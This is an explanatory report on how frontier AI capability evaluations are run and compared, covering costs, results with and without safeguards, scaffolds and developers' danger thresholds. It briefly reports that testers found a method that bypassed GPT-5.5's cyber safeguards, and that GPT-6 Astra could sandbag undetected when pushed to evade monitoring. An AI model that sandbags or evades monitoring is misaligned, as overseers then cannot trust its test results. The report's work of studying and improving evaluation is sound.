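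The last column assumes that a person spends $200 of working time checking each attempt. The largest budget is then the cheapest, because failed attempts are expensive. In a review of ways to measure capability, METR (2026) recommends counting all costs, including the cost of any experiments the model runs.

Cost per success is hard to estimate when successes are rare. Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, which is consistent with a true success rate from about 7% to 65%, so the expected cost per success could vary by a factor of almost ten. If a model never succeeds, the calculation gives no finite cost, even though another attempt might have worked.

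### Results with and without safeguards

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should report results both with and without safeguards, because each combination calls for a different decision:

| | With safeguards, the model reliably refuses | With safeguards, the model often complies |
|---|---|---|
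| **Without safeguards, tests find no dangerous ability** | Probably safe to release, even with open weights | May be safe to release, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Without safeguards, tests find a dangerous ability** | May be safe behind controlled access; the developer must protect the weights from theft | Needs stronger safeguards before any release |

Suppose developer A's model succeeds at a dangerous task 60% of the time without safeguards and 5% with them, while developer B's succeeds 20% of the time without safeguards and 15% with them. If both developers publish only the scores with safeguards, A's model looks a third as likely to succeed as B's. But if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards, A's model would be three times as likely to succeed.

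Bowen and colleagues reviewed the industry's reports in early 2025 and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. OpenAI had done so for o1. Google reported dangerous-capability results for Gemini 1.5 only with safeguards on. Anthropic used a "low-refusal" version but did not say how often it still refused, and Meta described some tests as "without guardrails" although the models kept refusing. To compare results, readers therefore need the refusal rate as well as a label such as "safeguards off".

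Some developers train a model to be useful and to refuse harmful requests at the same time, so a version without safeguards may not exist until the developer makes one. Developers may have security reasons to withhold detailed results. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers publish at least whether a model crossed a stated threshold, and give the details to government bodies.

The score with safeguards also depends on how hard the testers try to get around them. OpenAI reports that AISI's experts found a single method that bypassed GPT-5.5's safeguards on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. They then built custom software to apply the method automatically. A model that refuses nearly every plain request may refuse very few after this kind of work. Results with safeguards are comparable only if the testers attacked the safeguards with similar skill and resources.

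### Measuring the effort itself

If developers published a measure of effort next to each score, readers could compare scores obtained with similar effort. The number of tokens used is the easiest measure to record, but the same number can give very different scores depending on how testers divide it between runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, McFadyen and colleagues found that models solved 42% of questions in one long run, and 61% in at least one of ten shorter runs with the same total budget. On FrontierMath, dividing the budget this way added only about 3 points on average, and three of the newer models did worse. A token count also doesn't measure the quality of the prompt.

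Staff days would measure the time spent on prompts and tools, but not the skill of the staff. An engineer who helped build the model may achieve more in a day than an outsider does in a week. Testers can now have another model rewrite their prompts, so a thorough search for effective prompts may take very little staff time.

Measuring the testers' effort in money counts both computing and labour, and allows a comparison with what an attacker could afford. But a developer pays less to run its own model than a customer does, and prices fall over time. A $10,000 test in 2026 may involve far more computation than one in 2025.

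The slope of the score curve measures whether more tokens would still have helped. McFadyen and colleagues calculate it from the score at the token limit and the score at half that limit:

slope = (score at limit − score at half the limit) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. In the example of developers A and B, the model scores 30% at 50 million tokens and about 24.6% at 25 million, so the slope is about 18. McFadyen and colleagues treat anything below 1 as weak remaining growth. By that standard, all ten models they examined on AISI's shorter hacking tasks were still improving at 50 million tokens.

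A flat curve is harder to interpret. On The Last Ones, both the oldest and the newest model levelled off before 100 million tokens. The oldest was probably stuck, while the newest had already completed most of the steps. A curve can also flatten because of a poor prompt or scaffold, and its slope does not show what fine-tuning might have added. The slope is also not very precise. In a test with 500 runs, two extra successes in the second half of the budget move it from zero to about 1.3.

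METR's 2024 guidelines suggested a more direct check. The testers would state that they knew of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and ideally a second team would then try to find one. If the second team quickly raised the score by 20 points, the first had not tried hard enough, however many tokens or staff days it had reported. For this check, the developer has to give the second team enough access and time.

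## The software around the model, and when it goes undisclosed

Two testers who use the same model, questions and token budget can still get different scores if they put different software around the model. A language model only produces text, so to break into a simulated network or repair a program, it needs a scaffold, software that carries out its commands and sends back the results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that a test of an "agent" is always a test of the scaffold and the model working together.

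Many sources call the scaffold a harness, but "harness" has two meanings. Anthropic distinguishes the agent harness, which is the scaffold, from the evaluation harness, which runs the tests, records each step and grades the results. A developer that names only its "harness" may have disclosed how it recorded the runs but not what tools or memory the model had.

### What a scaffold does in a long task

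The core of a scaffold is a loop. The scaffold sends the model the task and a list of tools, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends the conversation back to the model. The loop repeats until the model submits an answer or uses up its budget.

The tools limit what the model can do. A model with only a command line, for example, cannot click through a website. A scaffold may also give the model memory, such as a file of notes. This helps with long tasks, which outgrow the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. When the window fills, some scaffolds delete the oldest messages, while others replace them with a summary, a method called compaction. Many models write private reasoning before each action, and a scaffold can keep that reasoning in the conversation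 or discard it.

Retries have a larger effect on longer tasks. Suppose a task has 30 steps, a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the run. The model completes 0.95³⁰, or 21%, of its runs. If the scaffold detects each failed step and lets the model try it once more, its chance of passing each step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75%, and it completes 93% of its runs. Real gains are usually smaller, because a model may repeat its mistake or do something it cannot undo.

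A scaffold can also collect several answers and submit the one that looks best. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each question correctly, and the scaffold collects five independent answers per question. At least one answer will be right for about 83% of questions. If the scaffold picks a correct answer for 80% of those questions, the score is about 67%. The developer could truthfully say that it graded one answer per question, and a reader might compare the 67% with another developer's score from a single attempt.

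### Where a bare scaffold fails

Suppose a test asks a model to open a database inside a simulated company network, a task that takes 60 actions. Each action and its output add 5,000 tokens to the conversation, and the context window holds 200,000 tokens, or 40 actions. At action 4, the model finds the database password in a configuration file.

A bare scaffold offers a command line and deletes the oldest messages when the context window is full. After action 44, it deletes the output of action 4, which contained the password. The model reaches the database at action 60, finds that it needs a password, and starts guessing. A richer scaffold summarises the conversation before the window fills, and also lets the model keep notes in case the summary leaves something out. The summary includes the password, so at action 60 the model looks it up and opens the database. The grader records one failure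 and one success, although the model found the password both times.

OpenAI found a similar failure when its models played ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. Players must explore each game to work out its rules and goal, and their score depends on how many actions they need compared with people. ARC-AGI-3 tests reasoning, not safety, but it has produced some of the clearest measurements of what a scaffold contributes.

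OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of GPT-5.6 Sol's difficulty with the benchmark to two features of the official scaffold. The scaffold discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, the scaffold also deleted the oldest messages, so the model could no longer see its early moves.

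OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced deletion with compaction. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol spent less time thinking before each action and followed more coherent strategies. It solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had solved any level beyond the first.

### How much the scaffold changes a score

OpenAI tests hacking, a dangerous ability, directly on simulated networks called cyber ranges. It reports that GPT-5.5 did better on them when the scaffold used compaction, and concludes that testing without compaction would understate what some models can do.

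The ARC-AGI-3 results illustrate how large such effects can be. OpenAI ran its own test of GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, compared two scaffolds for a later model in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Its standard scaffold gives every developer's model the same minimal interface and lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Its "provider adapter" uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations, which for OpenAI are retained reasoning and compaction. The figures for GPT-6.2 Astra are ARC Prize's, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

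| Model | Tester | Standard scaffold | With features built by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | ARC Prize | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | ARC Prize | 70.3% | 100% |

OpenAI had an interest in showing that its model deserved a higher score, but ARC Prize later found a larger gap with a newer model. Changing the scaffold also affected the score more than moving from one model to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 7.6 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the standard scaffold, while changing the scaffold raised GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points. A reader who compared the older model's 99.9% with the newer model's 70.3% would conclude that OpenAI's models had become much worse.

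No fixed correction would convert scores from one scaffold to the other, because the scaffold's effect depends on the other settings. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% on the standard scaffold and 98.0% with the adapter, a gap of about 80 points. At maximum effort, the standard-scaffold score rose to 62.7% while the adapter score barely changed, at 98.6%, which narrowed the gap to about 36 points.

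GPT-6 Astra's best run with the adapter scored higher and cost less than its best run on the standard scaffold, at about $19,000 compared with about $26,000. On games it solved with both scaffolds, the model used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Two developers who set equal token budgets may therefore allow their models quite different amounts of useful work, because one model uses much of its budget rediscovering information it had already found.

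Memory matters at every turn of these long games, so the gaps are probably larger than on many safety tests. In a test of single questions, the conversation never grows long enough for compaction to start. A long simulated attack on a network is more like the games, but evaluators would have to run tests of that kind to measure the size of the effect there.

A higher score with a new scaffold can also have other causes. On CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research, Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% and later 95%. Anthropic reports that the second run used a less restrictive scaffold, but its staff had also repaired the test. The original grader had marked "96.12" wrong because the reference answer was "96.124991…", some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness and could not be reproduced exactly. The 53-point rise combines the effects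 of the new scaffold and the repairs. OpenAI cites a separate CORE-Bench comparison from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public ranking of AI agents, in which switching to Anthropic's Claude Code software changed both the score and the cost.

A scaffold can also contain so much human work that the result is a poor measure of the model's own ability. The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on one familiar ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built scaffold, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The builders had in effect solved part of the first game themselves. Both figures could matter for a safety test. An attacker who repeatedly hits the same kind of target can justify the work of building a specialised scaffold, but the 97.1% would not show that the model could handle a new target.

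Sometimes the model itself extends the scaffold. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a scaffold that let it write and run code. For a maze game with moving guards, the model wrote separate programs to find routes, handle combat and predict the patrols. ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. It also warns that the conditions differed from those of its human tests, because the human players had no code interpreter or scratch pad. A human baseline therefore applies only to a particular scaffold and a particular form of the test.

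### One scaffold for every model, or the best for each

Testers who want to compare models must choose between giving every model the same scaffold and giving each model the scaffold that suits it best. Suppose that somebody could run the models of the invented developers A and B in three scaffolds on the same hacking test:

| Scaffold | A's model | B's model |
|---|---|---|
| Shared public scaffold | 30% | 40% |
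| A's private scaffold | 60% | 45% |
| B's private scaffold | 35% | 55% |

B's model leads by 10 points in the shared scaffold, but A's leads by 5 when each model runs in its own developer's scaffold. Both rankings are correct, but they measure different things. The shared scaffold removes differences in engineering, so the 10-point gap comes from the models and from how well the scaffold suits each one. The developers' own scaffolds show what each developer can do with its own model, which a government would want to know if it feared misuse by A's staff or by someone who had stolen A's model and software.

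The remaining two results would help a reader separate the model's effect on the score from the scaffold's. A's scaffold adds 30 points to A's model but only 5 to B's, so much of its value comes from how well it fits A's model. Developers usually cannot produce these results because they do not have each other's private software. Testing every model in every private scaffold would also take many more runs. With five developers, it would take 25 sets of runs, compared with 10 for testing each model once in a shared scaffold and once in its developer's private one.

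ARC Prize originally chose a minimal shared scaffold because it wanted to measure the model's general intelligence, not the intelligence of the people who built software for the task. That is a good reason for a reasoning test but a weaker one for a dangerous-capability test, because an attacker would use whatever software worked.

A shared scaffold isn't necessarily neutral either. OpenAI trains its models with their past reasoning kept in the conversation, so a scaffold that discards that reasoning puts them at a disadvantage. OpenAI suggests its own open-source coding software, Codex CLI, as a possible shared scaffold for coding tests. Rivals could reasonably object that it would suit OpenAI's models best.

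OpenAI also suggests a compromise, in which testers choose a small set of standard scaffolds in advance and run every model in the same set. METR uses this approach for its time horizons. Using several scaffolds reduces the risk that a single one suits a model badly, without requiring custom software for each model and task, which OpenAI considers ideal for drawing out ability but currently impractical.

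The right choice depends on what the tester wants to claim. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, published in May 2026, divides claims into three kinds:

| Claim | Suitable scaffold | What the evaluator should report about it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability: the model can do this kind of task | The strongest that a capable user would reasonably use | Why the set-up is a credible stand-in for that user |
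| Comparison: one model does better than another under equivalent conditions | One shared scaffold, or a fixed set chosen in advance | The shared tools, scoring and budget, and their known limitations |
| Safeguards: the protections withstand a given kind of attacker | The strongest that this attacker could credibly use | Which safeguards were on, and how much effort the testers made |

By this standard, readers who compare A's 60% with B's 55% are comparing two systems, each a model plus its scaffold. OpenAI says evaluators should label such results as a comparison of systems, which would stop readers from attributing the 5-point lead to the models alone. The guidance does not settle how to choose a scaffold for alignment tests, and OpenAI notes that a scaffold that supports longer tasks may also change which unintended behaviours appear.

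OpenAI's division is compatible with the rule of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science that grading must always match, while prompts and settings may differ with the purpose of the test. The Network leaves scaffold design to other guidance, but if we extend its rule to scaffolds, most of their parts may differ, because tools, memory and compaction affect how a model produces its answer. Feedback from the grader is an exception, and testers should match it even when they let the rest of the scaffold vary. If A's scaffold reports a wrong answer to the model and allows another attempt, while B's accepts the first answer, the two developers apply different scoring rules.

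Reporting both a shared and a private result avoids having to choose between the two questions. ARC Prize decided in September 2026 to show both on its leaderboard, clearly labelled. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 99.9% and 100%, so those scores no longer distinguish the models. Scores with the standard scaffold still leave room to measure progress, but they reflect how well a model performs under a handicap that many of its users would never impose.

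Readers need to know what changed between the two runs as well as both results, because the scores alone don't show what caused the gap. A's 30-point gain might come from months of engineering, or from one setting that the shared scaffold lacks. In OpenAI's tests on ARC-AGI-3, two settings almost tripled the score.

### What developers disclose, and why they hold back

Developers often describe some test settings without giving enough detail to reconstruct the set-up. In its August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 model report, OpenAI says that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound. That is useful to know, but other settings matter too. GPT-6 Astra's two scores at maximum effort on ARC-AGI-3 were 36 points apart, so a maximum-effort score in a weak scaffold can fall far below the model's real limit.

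Launch announcements can mix the model with its scaffold more freely. The opening of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model's ARC-AGI-3 score, 99.9%, without the standard result beside it. It also says that the new model with an updated Codex scaffold completes tasks on a web-browsing test 1.9 times as fast as the existing set-up with GPT-5.6 Sol. A customer who will use both the new model and the updated scaffold gets a fair idea of the product, but cannot tell how much of the gain came from the model.

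Developers have several reasons to withhold details of their scaffolds, including the scaffolds' commercial value. Some companies sell products built around them. Devin's makers, for example, put GPT-6 Astra into their coding agent's scaffold on the day the model launched. A developer that published its best scaffold would give rivals the results of its engineering.

The risk of misuse is a stronger reason for secrecy in some tests. A scaffold that helps a model break into networks in a test may help a criminal do the same with another model. This argument applies best to specialised attack software and does not justify secrecy about ordinary features such as the number of retries or the method of shortening a conversation.

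In other cases, disclosure would not let outsiders repeat the test. A scaffold may depend on internal tools or computing systems that nobody else has. ARC Prize's adapter, for instance, preserves GPT-6 Astra's private reasoning between requests in a form that ARC Prize cannot read. An outsider can use this feature through OpenAI's service, but cannot inspect the preserved reasoning or give a rival's model exactly the same memory.

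OpenAI recommends that reports on agents describe the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Some exception is necessary, but this one is so broad that a developer could withhold almost everything about its scaffold and still follow the recommendation. A narrower exception would require the developer to say which details it had left out and why.

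When a developer does not disclose its scaffold, mistakes are also harder to find. The Network advises outside evaluators to compare their early results with the developer's published scores, because a faulty or compressed version of a model can do worse without any visible error. But an evaluator who gets 40% where the developer reported 60% cannot tell whether the model is faulty or the scaffold is worse than the developer's.

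### A public scaffold beside the private one

A developer can disclose much about its scaffold without publishing the code. It can say whether the scaffold kept the model's private reasoning, how it handled conversations too long for the context window, how many retries and candidate answers it allowed, and whether the model received the grader's verdict. These facts would reveal many of the differences that make scores misleading, and most would be of little use to an attacker. But readers could not tell from a description how many points each feature added.

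The developer could run the same test in a public reference scaffold and publish the result next to the private one. In the example above, A would report 30% with the reference scaffold and 60% with its own, and B would report 40% and 55%. Readers would learn that B's model did better under shared conditions and that A's engineering added twice as many points as B's. They could also compare each developer's higher score with its danger threshold, without seeing the private scaffold's code.

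The reference result would also help check the testers' work. If a model scored lower with a developer's private scaffold than with the public one, the developer clearly had not drawn out the model's full ability. OpenAI already asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline in Codex so that they do not rely only on a stripped-down interface, but this applies only to OpenAI's models. Developers would have to agree on the same version of the same scaffold before readers could compare results across companies.

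Anyone with access to the model and the test could repeat the reference run, but readers would still have to trust the developer or an outside evaluator for the private figure. ARC Prize shows that the public part is feasible by running ARC-AGI-3 with an open-source scaffold, which outsiders can inspect and try on the public games.

The extra run would probably add little to a large developer's testing costs. GPT-6 Astra's best runs in ARC Prize's two scaffolds cost about $45,000 in total. The reference could be a general-purpose coding scaffold that is already public, so developers could keep specialised hacking scaffolds private for security.

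The reference scaffold would need maintenance. GPT-5.5 scored only 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3 with the official scaffold, which is very weak evidence of what the model could do with its usual memory. If new models come to depend on features that the reference scaffold lacks, its scores will increasingly understate their abilities. Its maintainers must then add those features and rerun older models in the new version, or readers will mistake improvements in the scaffold for improvements in the models.

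## How developers define their danger thresholds

Even when a score is fully documented, the developer has to compare it with a capability threshold to judge whether the model is dangerous. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have each written and published their own safety framework.

### The frameworks in force

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April, has two levels of threshold. A "High" model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a "Critical" model creates an unprecedented kind of risk. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced in August that the framework would change, but OpenAI was still applying these thresholds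 in September 2026.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets Critical Capability Levels, which mark abilities that could lead to severe harm without protections. Version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026, is the fourth version in under two years. It added Tracked Capability Levels, which mark lesser but still significant risks.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. The company's 2025 policy tied thresholds to numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic could release a model under the ASL-2 standard if the model's abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. It could release a model above them once it had put the stronger ASL-3 safeguards in place. When Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 in February, it said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from two years of use. Risk reports are central to the current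 version, which has rules for redacting them and for outside review. Its notes on the safety levels are in an appendix.

The table below compares OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's thresholds. It also includes a cyber threshold from Meta and the standard Anthropic's 2025 policy set for ASL-3 safeguards, both taken from *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

| Threshold | Whose ability | How much | Compared with | What follows |
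|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Biology:** OpenAI, High | People with a basic technical background | Meaningful help that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 | Strong security; misuse safeguards before outside release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or the model with laboratory equipment | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, or the model can produce a threat unaided | Not stated | Halt development until OpenAI has specified Critical-level safeguards |
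| Google DeepMind, Tracked | Actors with low to medium resources | Material risk of attacks that cause significant but not severe harm | No generative AI | Proportionate safeguards; review before outside release |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | Actors with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" | No generative AI | The same review plus a safety case; security level 2+ |
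| Anthropic, 2025 standard for ASL-3 safeguards | Users with realistic access and resources | Information that greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm | Other available tools | Safeguards must make this highly unlikely |
| **Cyber:** OpenAI, High | The model or its operator | Automates whole attacks on reasonably protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws automatically | Existing limits on the scale of attacks | Strong security; safeguards for outside release and large-scale internal use |
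| OpenAI, Critical | The model itself | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems, or carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated | Halt development, as for biology |
| Google DeepMind, Critical | Attackers, not further specified | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | No generative AI | Review and safety case; security level 2+ |
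| Meta | The model itself | Automates the takeover of a well-protected corporate network | Black-market prices, time taken and existing capabilities | Reduce the risk, or stop development |
| **AI research:** OpenAI, High | OpenAI's researchers | Equivalent to giving each a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant | The same researchers in 2024 | Strong security |
| OpenAI, Critical | The model or the company using it | A superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in one-fifth of the time for several months | Pace of progress in 2024 | Halt development, as for biology |
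| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Developers using the model | Progress "substantially accelerating" | Historical rates | Review and safety case; security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Any Google team that improves AI capabilities | Fully automates the team's work at about the same cost | The human team | Review and safety case; security level 4 |

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google DeepMind's security levels follow a scale from the research institute RAND, and they are recommendations that the company can adjust.

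Most of these thresholds depend on words such as "meaningful", "severe" and "substantially". OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research is an exception because it specifies a speed, five times the 2024 pace of AI progress. A sustained doubling of that pace would fall well short of OpenAI's threshold, but Google DeepMind could reasonably decide that the same doubling had reached its own acceleration level.

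### One set of biological results under two frameworks

Suppose that a developer recruits people with basic laboratory training and asks them to plan the production of a known biological agent. Experts then judge whether each plan would work. The figures are invented:

| What participants could use | Workable plans |
|---|---|
| Tools available in 2021 | 10% |
| The internet and AI models already on sale | 34% |
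| The new model, safeguards off | 40% |

Suppose also that the developer's analysts expect a successful attack with this agent to kill about 50 people.

Under OpenAI's framework, the model probably counts as High. The participants are novices by OpenAI's definition, the agent is a known threat, and the success rate is four times what it was with 2021 tools. OpenAI would then need strong security and misuse safeguards before releasing the model publicly.

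Google DeepMind's baseline, a world without generative AI, gives the same 30-point rise. But its threshold depends on how much expected harm the rise would add:

additional expected harm = attempts × rise in success rate × share of plans carried out × deaths per attack

If there are ten attempts in a decade and 5% of workable plans end in an attack, the result is 10 × 0.30 × 0.05 × 50, or 7.5 deaths per decade. Google DeepMind could reasonably place the model at its Tracked level, which does not require a safety case. If the agent could kill 20,000 people, the same trial result would give 3,000 deaths per decade, and the model would probably reach the Critical level. The trial measured only the 30-point rise. The other three numbers come from the threat model, the developer's account of who might cause harm and how.

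OpenAI could also interpret its threshold more narrowly, because it tracks biology only as a route to severe harm. But as written, the threshold depends first on whether novices can create the threat, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would result.

Comparing the new model with AI models already on sale would give a third result, a rise of only 6 points. Meta acts only when its model would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, so the new model might not meet Meta's threshold.

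A baseline that moves with the market can also miss a large change made in small steps. Suppose that the success rate is 10% with 2021 tools, that successive models raise it to 16%, 22%, 28%, 34% and 40%, and that a developer considers an increase of 15 points meaningful. The third model crosses that threshold if the baseline stays at 2021 tools, because it adds 18 points. If each model is instead compared with its predecessor, the increase is always 6 points and no model crosses the threshold, although the last one has quadrupled the original success rate. The argument for a moving baseline is that withholding a model prevents little harm if an attacker can get nearly the same help elsewhere.

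### From the wording to the decision

To get from a published threshold to a decision, a developer builds a threat model, designs tests based on it, sets a cut-off score for each test, and judges the combined evidence. Outsiders can usually see the threshold and the decision, but much less of the steps in between.

OpenAI's framework briefly describes each threat, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the full threat models. For biology, OpenAI tests five stages of making a weapon, from the idea to the release. Its automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores set in advance as signs that a model may have reached a danger level, but the framework doesn't give their values. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, also notes the lack of detail about the tests.

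When a model crosses an indicative threshold, OpenAI's advisory group can decide that the model has reached the danger level, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. The group makes a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject its recommendation. A board committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases but may redact or summarise it.

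Google DeepMind relies on its own discretion at an even earlier step. Its biological threshold refers to "reference scenarios" that its framework does not describe. To get early warning, the company sets "alert thresholds" below the danger level, which leaves time before the next full assessment. An alert may be based on test scores, expert opinion and other information. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the danger level. If it judges that the model is still far away and the risk is acceptable, it may raise the alert threshold. This is sensible if the test proved too easy, but an outsider who sees neither the old cut-off nor the new one cannot tell whether that was the reason or the company was relaxing its standard to let the model pass.

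For AI research, some of the evidence is inherently private. Google DeepMind plans to use information about how much its models speed up its own work. It reasons that its own experience is a good guide because no outside group is likely to try harder than Google to accelerate AI research. Another developer could not reproduce that measurement with any public test.

Meta has published more of its threat model. For its corporate-network scenario, it lists the techniques an attacker would chain together and gives completing complex hacking challenges as reliably as a professional as an example of an ability that would make the attack possible, so readers can see why a test of such challenges is relevant. But Meta aims to reduce risk to "moderate" levels without defining "moderate", so its final judgement is as hard to check as the others.

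### Ruling a danger in and ruling it out

Evidence rules a danger in when it shows that a model has the ability in question. It rules the danger out when it shows that the model lacks the ability. The same test rarely does both well, as a calculation with Bayes' rule illustrates:

odds after the test = odds before × (chance of the result if the model is dangerous ÷ chance if it is not)

Suppose that a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model could guide a novice through an attack. A test of background knowledge would pass 95% of models that have this ability, but also 60% of those that lack it. A realistic test of the whole task would pass 30% of models with the ability and 1% of those without. The reader's estimate then changes as follows:

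| Test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Background knowledge | 28% | 3% |
| The whole task | 88% | 15% |

The knowledge test is informative mainly when a model fails it, because failure helps rule out a danger. Once the best models pass every such test, developers lose their easiest way to rule a danger out, and a model's failure on the harder test is not a substitute.

OpenAI acknowledges part of this problem in its framework by treating any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on tests, makes failures even less informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when staff pushed it to evade monitoring. A success is still good evidence of ability if the model did not cheat. For models that may sandbag, OpenAI's framework calls for better elicitation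 or a cautious upper estimate of their true score.

The classification of Astra's hacking ability went through both stages. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the Critical level. OpenAI therefore began monitoring all use of Astra with tools before it was sure the model had reached that level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the threshold, the first OpenAI model to receive that classification.

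OpenAI supported the second announcement with evidence from tests and expert-led work. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built another version of the test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. While taking it, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In the expert-led work, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

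These results are strong evidence of the ability, and readers can compare them with the threshold, which OpenAI restated in the same document. The comparison still requires some judgement, because the Critical threshold refers to "many" well-protected systems and to work without human intervention, while the public account describes expert-led assessments of one browser and one operating system.

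A model reaches Google DeepMind's Tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when the company "cannot rule out" that the model, without further protections, would significantly undermine human control. A model can therefore reach this level without having shown any such behaviour. When two developers announce that a model has "reached a threshold", one may mean that it found a danger and the other only that it could not rule one out.

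### A critique from 2025, and what later reports changed

In 2025 AI Lab Watch, a website that graded AI companies' safety practices, argued that the companies' evaluation reports mostly did not support their claims. The companies often reported that a model performed well on dangerous tasks but concluded that it was below the threshold, usually without explaining why those results indicated safety.

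OpenAI's o3 illustrates the complaint. It scored twice as high as expert virologists on SecureBio's troubleshooting test, yet in the month of its release OpenAI stated in its framework that even its most advanced models were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in biology. Both could be true, but OpenAI's claim needs evidence about the steps of an attack that the test does not cover.

The Astra announcement in 2026 was a clear improvement because OpenAI quoted the threshold, described the evidence that met it and explained why it had replaced a test that might be contaminated. This claim was also easier to support than a claim that a model is safe, because a working attack demonstrates an ability directly. The 2025 critique mainly concerned claims of safety, which have to be inferred from a model's failures. OpenAI's summary of the GPT-6 Astra release explains the cyber classification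 but does not give a biological one, and refers readers to the full model report. McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard addresses this weakness with criteria on falsification, meaning the results that would have changed a developer's conclusion.

### Why "below threshold" does not mean equal risk

Two models can both be below their developers' thresholds and pose quite different risks. One reason is that a model just below the threshold gets the same classification as one that failed every task. The developers may also have used different baselines or relied on different evidence.

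Crossing a threshold triggers protections, which further complicates the comparison. On OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier and less capable model that OpenAI had not classified as Critical. Astra's greater ability makes each request it does answer more dangerous, so the refusal rates don't show which model poses more risk overall, and neither do the classifications.

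Risk also depends on how widely a developer releases a model. If model A is half as likely as model B to help an attacker succeed, but 20 times as many attackers can reach it, model A adds ten times as much expected harm.

Competitors' releases can also affect a developer's safeguards. If another company releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own, as long as this does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor. Google DeepMind may judge that a release adds little risk if similar models with weaker safeguards are already available. The same classification can therefore lead to different safeguards at different times, even within one company.

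### Twelve frameworks against 65 criteria

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025 by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, is the most detailed comparison of the frameworks. It scores twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria drawn from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria are grouped into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governing the process.

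The researchers read only the frameworks, not the model reports. They gave each criterion one of seven scores between 0% and 100%, and scored firm commitments higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more checked all the scores for consistency. The table gives the overall scores and the scores for risk analysis and evaluation, the area that covers thresholds.

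| Developer | Overall | Risk analysis and evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 16% |
| xAI | 16% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 5% |
| **Median** | **18%** | **17%** |
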